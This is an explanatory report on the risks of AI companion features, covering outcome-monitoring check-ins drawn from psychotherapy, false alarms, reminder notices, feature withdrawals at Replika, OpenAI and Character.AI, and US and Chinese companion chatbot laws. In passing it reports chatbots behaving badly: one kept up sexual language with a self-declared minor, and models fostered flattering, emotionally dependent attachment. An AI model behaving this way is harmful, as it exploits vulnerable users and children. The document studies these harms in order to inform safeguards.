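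People have less reason to lie when a default is easy to change, because they can switch the feature on themselves. Signals such as hours of use are also harder to fake than answers to a form. Scanning conversations creates a more serious problem, because users who learn that they can lose their companion by mentioning despair may stop mentioning it.

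## Do check-ins during use catch harm in time?

Even the fairly good screening test in the earlier example would let 10 of the 50 harmed users into companion mode. Check-ins give the company a second chance to find them by measuring how each user is doing at intervals after the feature is turned on. The best-studied comparison is psychotherapy, which also works through conversation and leaves a minority of people worse off.

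### What therapists miss

*Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) reports that between 5% and 10% of adults in psychotherapy trials finish worse off than they started. It cites rates of 14% and 24% among children in routine care. Therapy did not cause all of this worsening, since some patients were already getting worse when they arrived.

The deterioration rate also depends on how researchers measure it. They often count a patient as having deteriorated if their questionnaire score worsens by more than measurement error is likely to explain. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing* describes an Australian evaluation in which the rate ranged from zero to 40%, depending on the method.

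Therapists are poor at spotting clients who will get worse. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with their clients' outcomes. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients at their clinic got worse, but they predicted it for only three of 550 clients, when 40 actually did. By the third session, a questionnaire that clients filled in before each session had picked out 86% of those who went on to deteriorate, according to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022).

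### How outcome monitoring works

In outcome monitoring, the patient fills in a questionnaire before treatment, to set a baseline, and again before every session. One such questionnaire, the OQ-45, has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and how well the person is coping with work and other roles.

Software compares each new score with the course expected from earlier patients who started out about equally distressed. The comparison matters because an unchanged score can be a bad sign if similar patients had usually improved by that point.

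If a client's progress falls too far behind the expected course, the therapist receives an alarm. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* gives an example with two warning lines, for a scale on which higher scores are better. One line is about 20 points below the expected course, and the other is about 18 points below the client's starting score. A client who doesn't improve as others do can cross the first line without getting worse.

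The last step is a planned response to the alarm. In the OQ system, the therapist receives a warning that the patient may drop out or end up worse, with advice to review the therapeutic relationship, the patient's motivation and their support from other people. A second questionnaire helps the therapist find the cause. Lambert and Shimokawa describe a student whose scores worsened as her wedding approached. The second questionnaire pointed to weak social support, and her therapist discovered that her parents disapproved of the marriage. He began helping her improve relations with them, and her scores recovered. The case illustrates how the alarm is meant to be used, but one case can't show that the alarm made the difference.

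### Does monitoring halve deterioration?

Lambert and Shimokawa concluded that these systems can halve the number of patients who deteriorate. Their strongest evidence came from six studies of the OQ system, totaling 6,151 patients. The table covers only patients whose progress had fallen behind the expected course.

| Who received what | Deteriorated | Improved substantially |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 20% | 22% |
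| Therapist saw progress and alarms | 9% | 38% |
| Therapist and client both saw them | 15% | 45% |
| Therapist also had tools for finding the problem | 6% | 53% |

These figures include only clients who completed treatment as planned, which may make the system look more effective than it is. The researchers also measured success with the same questionnaire that produced the alarms, and Lambert had helped to develop it.

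Later evidence shows a smaller benefit. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average. In the 26 studies that reported deterioration, 5.4% of patients got worse without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.16, 95% interval 0.99 to 1.35). Even at the favourable end of that interval, feedback would cut the odds of deterioration by only about a quarter, so it is unlikely to halve deterioration in general.

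Part of the gap arises because the early figures cover only off-track clients, who made up between 11% and 33% of clients in the OQ studies. Cutting their deterioration rate from 20% to 9% would prevent about 12 to 36 cases per 1,000 clients overall, compared with eight in the later estimate. The average benefit also varied by measure, from 0.19 standard deviations on the questionnaire used for feedback to only 0.08 on a separate one. Patients may learn to answer a familiar questionnaire more positively, or therapists may concentrate on the problems it covers.

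Helping therapists respond to a check-in seems to matter more than the measurement itself. Among off-track patients in the 2021 analysis, showing therapists the raw scores had almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations). Adding an expected course raised this to 0.12, and adding tools for finding and solving the problem raised it to 0.36. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed. But *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) also reports that alarms can be demoralising when nobody explains what to do about them.

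Many therapists do nothing with the information. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* (Lucock, Halstead and colleagues, 2015) found that therapists in a British health service trial of a traffic-light system seldom acted on the reports, even by discussing them with patients or supervisors. In an earlier Dutch study, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their patients benefited. A company that collected users' answers but didn't act on them could expect similarly little benefit.

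### When a check is a condition of supply

Medicine has sometimes made a check compulsory, as with clozapine. Clozapine is generally the most effective drug for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025), and reduces suicide risk more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections.

Under a US programme that began in 2015, patients taking clozapine had blood tests weekly at first, then every two weeks and finally monthly. Pharmacists had to verify the white blood cell count before they dispensed the drug (Powers Health, *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia*, 2025). A missing result could therefore interrupt treatment for a severe illness.

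In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting patients, doctors and pharmacists to take part in the programme, and it formally ended the programme that June. In its safety notice, the FDA (2025) explained that the risk from clozapine remained but the programme was no longer necessary and might keep patients from getting treatment. ACCP's *Clozapine Update April 2025* adds that the FDA expected the change to reduce the burden on health care. The drug keeps its boxed warning and the FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a pharmacist can now dispense it without seeing a result.

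A blood count can reveal a dangerous change before an infection starts, and it doesn't depend on what patients notice or are willing to report. No check-in for an AI companion has either advantage. If regulators judged it too strict to make even a blood count a condition of supply, a company should hesitate before it switches off a companion because a user skipped a questionnaire.

### A check-in for companion mode

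A check-in should ask about the user's life rather than the product. A few questions per round would be enough, such as how often the user met friends in the past week, how they slept, how lonely they felt, and whether they had tried and failed to use the companion less. Questions about events are useful because users can answer them accurately without knowing what caused any change in their lives.

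The company would need a baseline check-in before the user turns on companion mode, and preferably two, in case the first falls on an unusually good day. It could use people still waiting for the feature in a staggered trial to estimate how responses would change without it, so that seasonal changes would not set off alarms.

Monthly check-ins seem a reasonable start for harm that builds up over a few months. Clozapine patients had tests most often at the start of treatment, but the companion trials don't show when harm usually begins, so there is little reason yet to concentrate check-ins in the first weeks. Asking more often would also annoy people and lead them to stop answering.

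It is less clear who should see the answers. In Lambert and Shimokawa's figures, off-track clients deteriorated more often when both they and their therapist saw the feedback (15%) than when only the therapist did (9%), although more of them improved too. In their 2021 analysis, de Jong and colleagues found the same average benefit, 0.15 standard deviations, whether or not patients saw the feedback. A chatbot has no therapist to receive an alarm, so the user will usually have to act on it. The company could reserve human review for serious answers and tell users in advance who will read them.

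Automatically telling people that they may be unwell could itself harm them. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a randomised trial of this risk. After one month, depression had worsened in 5.7% of people who received general feedback, 2.0% who received tailored feedback and 2.9% who received none. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the true effect of general feedback could plausibly range from slightly less deterioration than with no feedback to more than four times as much. After six months, the rate was highest in the group with no feedback. These results are mildly reassuring about automatic messages, especially tailored ones.

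The app's response to an alarm should depend on how serious the alarm is. The mildest response is a question, such as "You're seeing friends less than you were in March. Is that what you want?" If the user is unhappy about the change, the app could offer to make the companion less affectionate or send fewer late-night messages. The next step could be a pause that keeps the companion's memories. If the user shows signs of suicidal intent or psychosis, the app should bring in a human immediately.

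Starting with a question makes sense because a check-in can show that someone is getting worse, but not whether the companion is the cause. The user may be going through a divorce, and the companion may be helping them cope. A pause would not show the cause either, since an attached user may feel worse because they miss the companion. As with screening, a strong automatic response would also give users a reason to hide their troubles, and Lambert and Shimokawa warn that monitoring depends on accurate answers.

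In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, experts agreed that short-term worsening can be part of therapeutic change, though professionals should monitor it and support the patient. A company should be cautious about explaining a companion user's worsening this way. A therapist who asks a frightened patient to face what they fear has reason to expect distress followed by relief, but a companion's affectionate evening chats follow no plan that would justify that expectation.

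### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

A star rating is the easiest check-in to run, but it measures enjoyment rather than harm. If the 50 harmed users enjoy companion mode more than the others do, as in the earlier example, they will give it the highest ratings. Users who disliked it and left would no longer rate it, so the average score could rise while the harm continued.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, analysed 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 users of the companion chatbot Replika in the three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano. How much users liked the chatbot did not correlate with their well-being. Signs of distress and negative remarks about oneself accompanied greater liking for the chatbot, while a largely different set of distress signs accompanied declines in self-esteem and social health. A study of 52 people can easily miss a correlation of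 0.2, so the thesis doesn't prove that liking and well-being are unrelated, but it gives companies a reason not to treat one as a measure of the other.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a check-in wrongly flags 5% of unharmed users in each monthly round. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 46% of unharmed users at least once in a year (1 − 0.95^12). That is about 437 of the 950 users whom companion mode helps.

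Requiring confirmation greatly reduces this number but delays the response to real harm. The table assumes that each check catches a harmed user half the time and that all errors are independent.

| Rule for an alarm | Unharmed users flagged in a year, of 950 | Average rounds until a harmed user is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One bad result | 437 | 2 |
| Bad result, confirmed by another check a week later | 28 | 4 |
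| Bad results two months in a row | 25 | 6 |

The quick second check looks best if the company's response to a bad result is at all disruptive. It prevents nearly as many false alarms as waiting for the next month's result, and it finds harmed users two months sooner on average. If the response is only a friendly question, the company could act on a single bad result and accept the false alarms.

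Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone whose baseline was measured during a holiday may look worse every month afterwards. Fewer people would then receive a false alarm, but those people would receive it repeatedly, and a second check would not clear them. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for nine symptoms, in which each symptom's alarm went off before 10% of treatments. At least one alarm went off before 35.7% of treatments, compared with about 61% if the alarms had been independent.

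The same simulation shows a danger in suppressing alarms. When the researchers limited alarms to 10% of treatments by applying one high risk threshold to every symptom, the system produced none for anxiety or nausea, the symptoms that worsened least often. A company that kept only the alarms it was most confident in could also miss its rarest harms.

People who start out well are especially likely to trigger false alarms, because they have more room to get worse and their first score may have been unusually good. In the Australian evaluation, the mildest cases showed the most deterioration. False alarms are also common for therapists using the OQ system. Only 20% of off-track clients whose therapists received no feedback ended up worse, so about four in five alarms would have been false.

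### Reminders and break prompts

A check-in is meant to find out how a user is doing. A reminder such as "I am not human" goes to every user and doesn't help the company identify who is in trouble. Some places, including New York and California, now require such reminders.

The argument for check-ins is that people may depend less on an AI companion if they keep in mind that it can't feel anything for them. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that one disclosure at the start is not enough, and that chatbots should give frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations. For users who show signs of crisis, it makes the stronger proposal that chatbots stop echoing delusions and direct them to human support. Reminders have an obvious use for anyone losing track of what they are talking to, such as a young child or a person becoming delusional.

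In the opinion paper *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue against relying on such reminders. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains, they point to several studies in which people knew their companion was a machine and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminding them that it isn't human could therefore strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it.

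They also think the notices could hurt isolated users. Someone who feels a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when told it isn't a person. At the extreme, they fear a notice could encourage a suicidal user to try to "join" the companion in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message.

The first point is a persuasive reply to the idea that attached users are simply confused, but it doesn't show that reminders are useless. A person can know a fact without having it in mind at two in the morning. The claim that reminders deepen attachment is more speculative. People may confide in chatbots because chatbots aren't human, but it doesn't follow that being reminded of this makes them confide more. We can't tell from one death how often reminders endanger people, but it is reason enough to be careful with reminders during a crisis.

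In an interview for Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo said there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and called for research into their wording and timing. A company could randomly assign users to a single reminder at sign-up, a reminder every few hours, or reminders that stop during emotional conversations, and then compare attachment, loneliness and distress. Until there are results, a calm reminder at the start of a session seems safer than one that interrupts someone describing their despair.

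Break prompts, such as OpenAI's pop-up in ChatGPT, respond to the length of a session. A prompt that users can dismiss with one tap may have as little effect as TikTok's time limit for teenagers reportedly had. Break prompts also miss anyone who spends half an hour with an AI companion every evening instead of phoning a friend, because no single session is long. A company could test its prompts with a micro-randomised trial, but it should measure sleep and later use as well as whether users log off.

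### Harm that check-ins miss

Monthly check-ins will usually miss sudden harm. If a crisis develops over three days, a check-in every 28 days has only about an 11% chance of falling within that period, and the user must still answer honestly. Monitoring conversations as they happen suits these cases better, but it can still miss harm. *Confiding in AI* also applied an automated test based on OpenAI's behaviour rules to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The test reliably flagged the worst failures but was inconsistent on the less acute exchanges that build up to a crisis.

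A check-in may also miss the harm when a user likes what is hurting them. They may honestly report that they feel fine, especially if the companion has gradually replaced people they no longer miss. Asking how often they see friends would reveal the change, but they can reply that they prefer it this way, and the company can't easily tell whether that is a considered choice or part of the harm. They may also stop answering. If the company switched off the companion for anyone who stopped answering, it would also cut off people who are doing well but dislike questionnaires, much as the clozapine rules could keep patients from a drug they needed.

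## What happens when a feature people already rely on is changed?

If a company finds that companion mode harms too many people, it can turn the mode off by default for new users, who lose nothing they already had. But turning it off for someone who has confided in it every evening for a year can hurt that person, even if they would have been better off never starting.

Suppose the earlier totals cover one year and harm counts double. Among 1,000 users, leaving the feature on gives −250 units a year and never offering it gives 0, so it should be off by default for new users. Now suppose that suddenly removing the feature causes a one-time loss of 0.1 units from disruption for each of the 950 users it helps, and 3 units from grief for each of the 40 harmed users who still have it. These losses total 215 units, or 430 counted double. Removal is therefore worse than leaving the feature on over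 the first year (−430 against −250), but better by the end of the second (−430 against −500).

The example assumes that removal hurts the 40 most, which is plausible if the companion harms them because they depend on it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users who had invested more in a companion, judging by their subscriptions, mourned more when its identity seemed to change. But the most attached users are not necessarily the 40, and some may be housebound people whom the feature helps a great deal.

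### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika used to let subscribers have sexual conversations with their AI companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companions.

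De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the weeks before the removal with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Daily posts rose from 93 to 374. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers used software to classify emotions, sometimes wrongly. When two of them read 100 posts that it had labelled sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

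The posts stop at the end of February, so they can't show whether the reversal in March helped. The same researchers tested whether a reversal would help by asking 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group were told they could return to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

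| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return to the previous version reduced expected mourning by about a quarter, but it remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the offer made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference.

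Users can feel a loss even when an update improves their AI companion. In another experiment with 302 users, expected mourning rose from 14 to 21 when the update only made the companion better at understanding language. It rose to 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands of other people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them. All these users were predicting their reactions, and people may cope better or worse than they expect.

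### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as an upgrade, but many users protested, some because they used GPT-4o for work and others because they thought of it as a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

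Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai infers that taking away the choice turned private losses into collective protest. The association can't prove this, but it suggests that letting people choose might reduce their anger more than their grief.

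Users who chose the restored GPT-4o were also not guaranteed to get it. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who kept GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they wanted comfort. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing that it would.

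*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement, not its first removal. The retirement was permanent and the protesters had had six months to organise, so the later peak doesn't show that notice was useless. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives or ways to move to them.

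These protests are hard to interpret as evidence about users' welfare. OpenAI had described less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the people most upset may have included those it most wanted to protect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Protest therefore isn't proof that the model was good for the protesters, but their distress would be real either way and shouldn't be dismissed on these grounds.

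### Character.AI excludes teenagers, then goes bankrupt

Character.AI gave more notice and made its change in stages. In October 2025, after a teenager's suicide and legal pressure, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access on 25 November.

Little is known about how exclusion affected the teenagers' well-being. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one who wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others accepted a ban on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative uses too. The case for restriction was also strong. Another user reported that a chatbot continued to use sexual language after they told it they were underage.

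Some teenagers had already stopped by choice. According to *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), the most common reason they gave was that they had gradually realised how badly the app had affected their lives. Others gradually stopped once they began to spend time with new people. One explained that after finding a boyfriend, "I had the real thing". A teenager who loses access on a fixed date may not yet have recognised the app's effects or begun to spend time with new people.

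The ban was also easy to evade. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes weak enforcement that let young people sign up with a false age, and anecdotal reports that they still got in. The most attached teenagers have the strongest reason to lie about their age, and those who did would be registered as adults, so safeguards meant for minors would not cover them.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the company would wind down the platform if it found no suitable bid. In the meantime, the service would stay up and users could export their data. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the platform had roughly 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children.

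The service will probably survive for adults. On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with an offer of over $32 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, and that 42 attorneys general had moved to block a sale because of children's private chats. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but no accounts of users under 18 will transfer to the buyer. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval. The hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the sale around the end of the month.

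### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) looks for patterns across 30 such changes, made on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Fifteen were made for safety or legal reasons, 11 for commercial reasons and five as part of ordinary product development, with one change counted twice.

The researchers could analyse 19 of the changes statistically. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities about the platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the posts for language of grief. They then used a statistical model to project the trend from before each change and measured how far later posts departed from it. The model also used posts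 from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for events that affected everyone.

The table shows changes in the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress. The first column shows the immediate jump after an average disruption. The other two show how much larger the jump was for certain kinds of change. A dash means no effect passed the study's statistical threshold.

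| Expressed in posts | Average disruption | Extra if it cut off part of the relationship | Extra if users got no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

The average effects are modest. If 10 posts in 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 11. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 11.5% figure runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

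The worst reactions followed changes that removed or sharply restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship. Examples include Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but not an update that only made GPT-4o more flattering. Such changes can end a relationship even when the service stays online. The service remained available after all five changes that narrowed what users could discuss or role-play, yet all five were in the more disruptive group.

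Only eight of the 30 disruptions came with practical help, such as conversation exports, temporary access to the old model or refunds. Without such help, loneliness jumped more at first, but its odds then fell about 3.8% a day faster, so the difference would have disappeared in about ten days. Poor advance communication had no detectable effect on the immediate jump, but depression then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to changes that companies had explained beforehand.

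Do and colleagues found no sign that changes aimed at vulnerable groups, such as children, went worse than other changes. They compared only 19 changes, so this is weak evidence that vulnerable users cope as well as others. The sample also leans towards controversial changes, because most needed a documented complaint to be included.

### What forum posts can show

Forum posts can show that some people grieve after a change, when their grief starts and what they think they have lost, but not how many users feel that way. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, equivalent to about 0.15% of the app's roughly 2.5 million active users, and not all of them were necessarily distressed. In Wu's collection, 6,270 accounts wrote an average of ten posts each in support of a model in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

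Users' silence is also hard to interpret. Most of those who posted nothing may not have cared, but some may have been too upset to write, and others may have been relieved. For example, a teenager who slept better after losing access would have had little reason to post about it on Reddit.

Distressed posts can increase without anyone becoming more distressed. When the number of Replika posts quadrupled, many may have come from people who had rarely posted before. Software that looks for the vocabulary of suicide may also flag users who describe a companion as dead. Two weeks of posts can't show whether people were better off a year later, which a company would most need to know before removing a harmful feature.

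A company could learn much more by running the staggered trial described earlier in reverse, removing the feature from existing users on randomly chosen dates. The results would also cover people who never post.

### At once, gradually, for newcomers only, or by asking

**Changing everything at once** protects people soonest. It is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and immediate, as when a chatbot sends sexual messages to a child. Even then, a company can often give some warning. An experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that people warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. Companies could also help users say goodbye. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed for the end of users'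 relationships with chatbots.

**Tapering** reduces a feature in steps. Doctors usually withdraw benzodiazepines and opioids this way after long use, because the body has adapted to the drug and stopping suddenly can cause severe symptoms, including seizures with benzodiazepines. Doctors can slow the taper if a patient struggles. The forum post *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* lists a similar idea, gradual "sunset modes" for AI companions, in its summary of a paper's recommendations.

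Reducing a companion's warmth differs from reducing a medicine's dose, because half a tablet still contains the same drug, while a companion with half the warmth may seem like a different person. In the imagined updates, people mourned a companion that had turned cold. Reducing the hours of use instead would at least preserve its character. The last step may be the hardest, though, because going from ten minutes a day to none ends the relationship.

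Reducing hours also affects people unevenly. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the platform, according to KQED. If teenagers' use was similar in 2025, the two-hour limit changed little for a typical teenager, but one who chatted for seven hours a day lost five of them immediately. A limit based on each person's own use would be closer to how doctors taper a drug. Nobody appears to have tested whether tapering use of a companion reduces distress, and tapering prolongs exposure for anyone the companion is harming.

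**Keeping the old setting for existing users** avoids forcing a loss on anyone. Replika did this when it restored the earlier version only for people who had joined before February 2023. In the companion mode example, this approach would stop the harm to newcomers, but the 40 harmed users would stay at −250 units a year. The company also has to keep the old version running. GPT-4o's users got the model back for six months and then lost it, so a company that can't promise to keep an old setting should say from the start how long it will last.

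**Asking each user** preserves choice, which seemed to matter a great deal to GPT-4o's defenders. Suppose that, when asked, 10 of the 40 harmed users and 95 of the other 950 choose to switch companion mode off. The yearly total rises from −250 to −45, without the grief of a forced removal. But if the harmed users are no more willing than the others to switch it off, only four of them do, and the total rises only to −225.

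More users might agree to try a month without the companion if they were sure they would get it back unchanged. If they felt worse during that month, though, it might only be because they missed it.

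## What do laws and published model rules now set as the default?

Lawmakers have begun to set some of these defaults. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion bot laws that 12 US states had passed by 1 September 2026. As of December, only the New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added second, stricter laws that also take effect in 2027.

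### The laws in force

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines as systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts products that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, so a general assistant might be exempt even when people use it as a companion, as most participants in Sahandi and Banks's study did.

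Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the company must tell every user at the start of an interaction that they are not talking with a human. It need not give this opening notice more than once a day, but it must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Under *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the section on crises, the company must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service. Neither section mentions a way for users to opt out. The state attorney general enforces both, and *Enforcement* allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

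The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever the company built it for. The company must give a crisis referral to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, but it has to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them "by default" at least every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't specify whether the minor may switch the reminder off. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

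China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services offered to the public that simulate a human personality in continuous emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits.

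The Chinese rules also require a company to assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Repeating the assessment as use grows makes sense because a small pilot can easily miss rare harms.

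### Stricter defaults from 2027

California's second law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18. Long-term memory and push notifications are off, sessions are limited to an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager can't dismiss the limit with a tap, as they could with TikTok's. Like Character.AI's two-hour limit, the daily limit would mostly affect heavier users.

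This law may also affect adults. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. If it applies them to everyone, it can't change the four settings for a user until it knows that user is an adult. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that many other states' protections begin only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

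New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes further. It lists 12 "unsafe" features that a company may not offer unless it has checked that the user is an adult. They include claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user, and using personal information from any earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. These features make up nearly all of companion mode. The law also defines a covered chatbot much more broadly than New York's first law does, and would cover most general assistants. A company cannot rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult, and parents cannot switch the features back on.

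The table compares the main defaults in the two states.

| Law | Who gets the default | What the default is | Who can change it | Who can sue | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | All users of AI companions | AI notice daily and every three hours; crisis referral | No opt-out in the law | Attorney general | In force |
| California, SB 243 | All users | Crisis referral | No opt-out in the law | Injured people | In force |
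| California, SB 243 | Known minors | AI and break reminder every three hours | The law doesn't say | Injured people | In force |
| New York, second law | Anyone not shown to be an adult | 12 features off | Users who pass an age check | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't check ages | Memory and push notifications off; time limits | A linked parent, or the company once it knows the user is an adult | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | July 2027 |

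California's change of rules may leave a gap. On 1 January 2027, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but most of its replacements don't apply until 1 July. Unless another provision covers the interval, neither law will require companies to send minors break reminders during those six months.

The two states also treat memory differently in a crisis. California lets a chatbot keep using information it needs to keep a child safe. New York's second law has no such exception, so if a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday, the chatbot apparently isn't allowed to use that information on Tuesday. A company might be able to keep a separate safety record that the chatbot doesn't use, and the attorney general can settle the question through regulations.

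### Who the rules miss

Sending a notice to every user avoids the need to identify who is at risk. But the three-hour interval is so long that someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night will see only New York's opening notice. In California, an adult who understands that the companion is a machine may never see a notice. It is also disputed whether such reminders help.

Rules based on age don't protect isolated adults, including the housebound and the recently bereaved. Suppose 10 of the 50 users whom companion mode harms are under 18. Even a perfect age check would protect only those 10, and the other 40 would still lose a total of 600 units. An imperfect check would also fail to protect teenagers who got past it by lying about their age. Teenagers who benefit from a companion would lose access to it.

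An age check can also deter adults. Some will refuse to scan their face or show an ID, and they are not necessarily the ones at risk. New York reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must work without a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require crisis referral, which covers both adults and children and barely affects contented users. But a referral is usually triggered only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, so someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends and says they are happy about it usually wouldn't get one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will also require an escalating response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, which should help people who ignore the first hotline number but not people who never mention a crisis.

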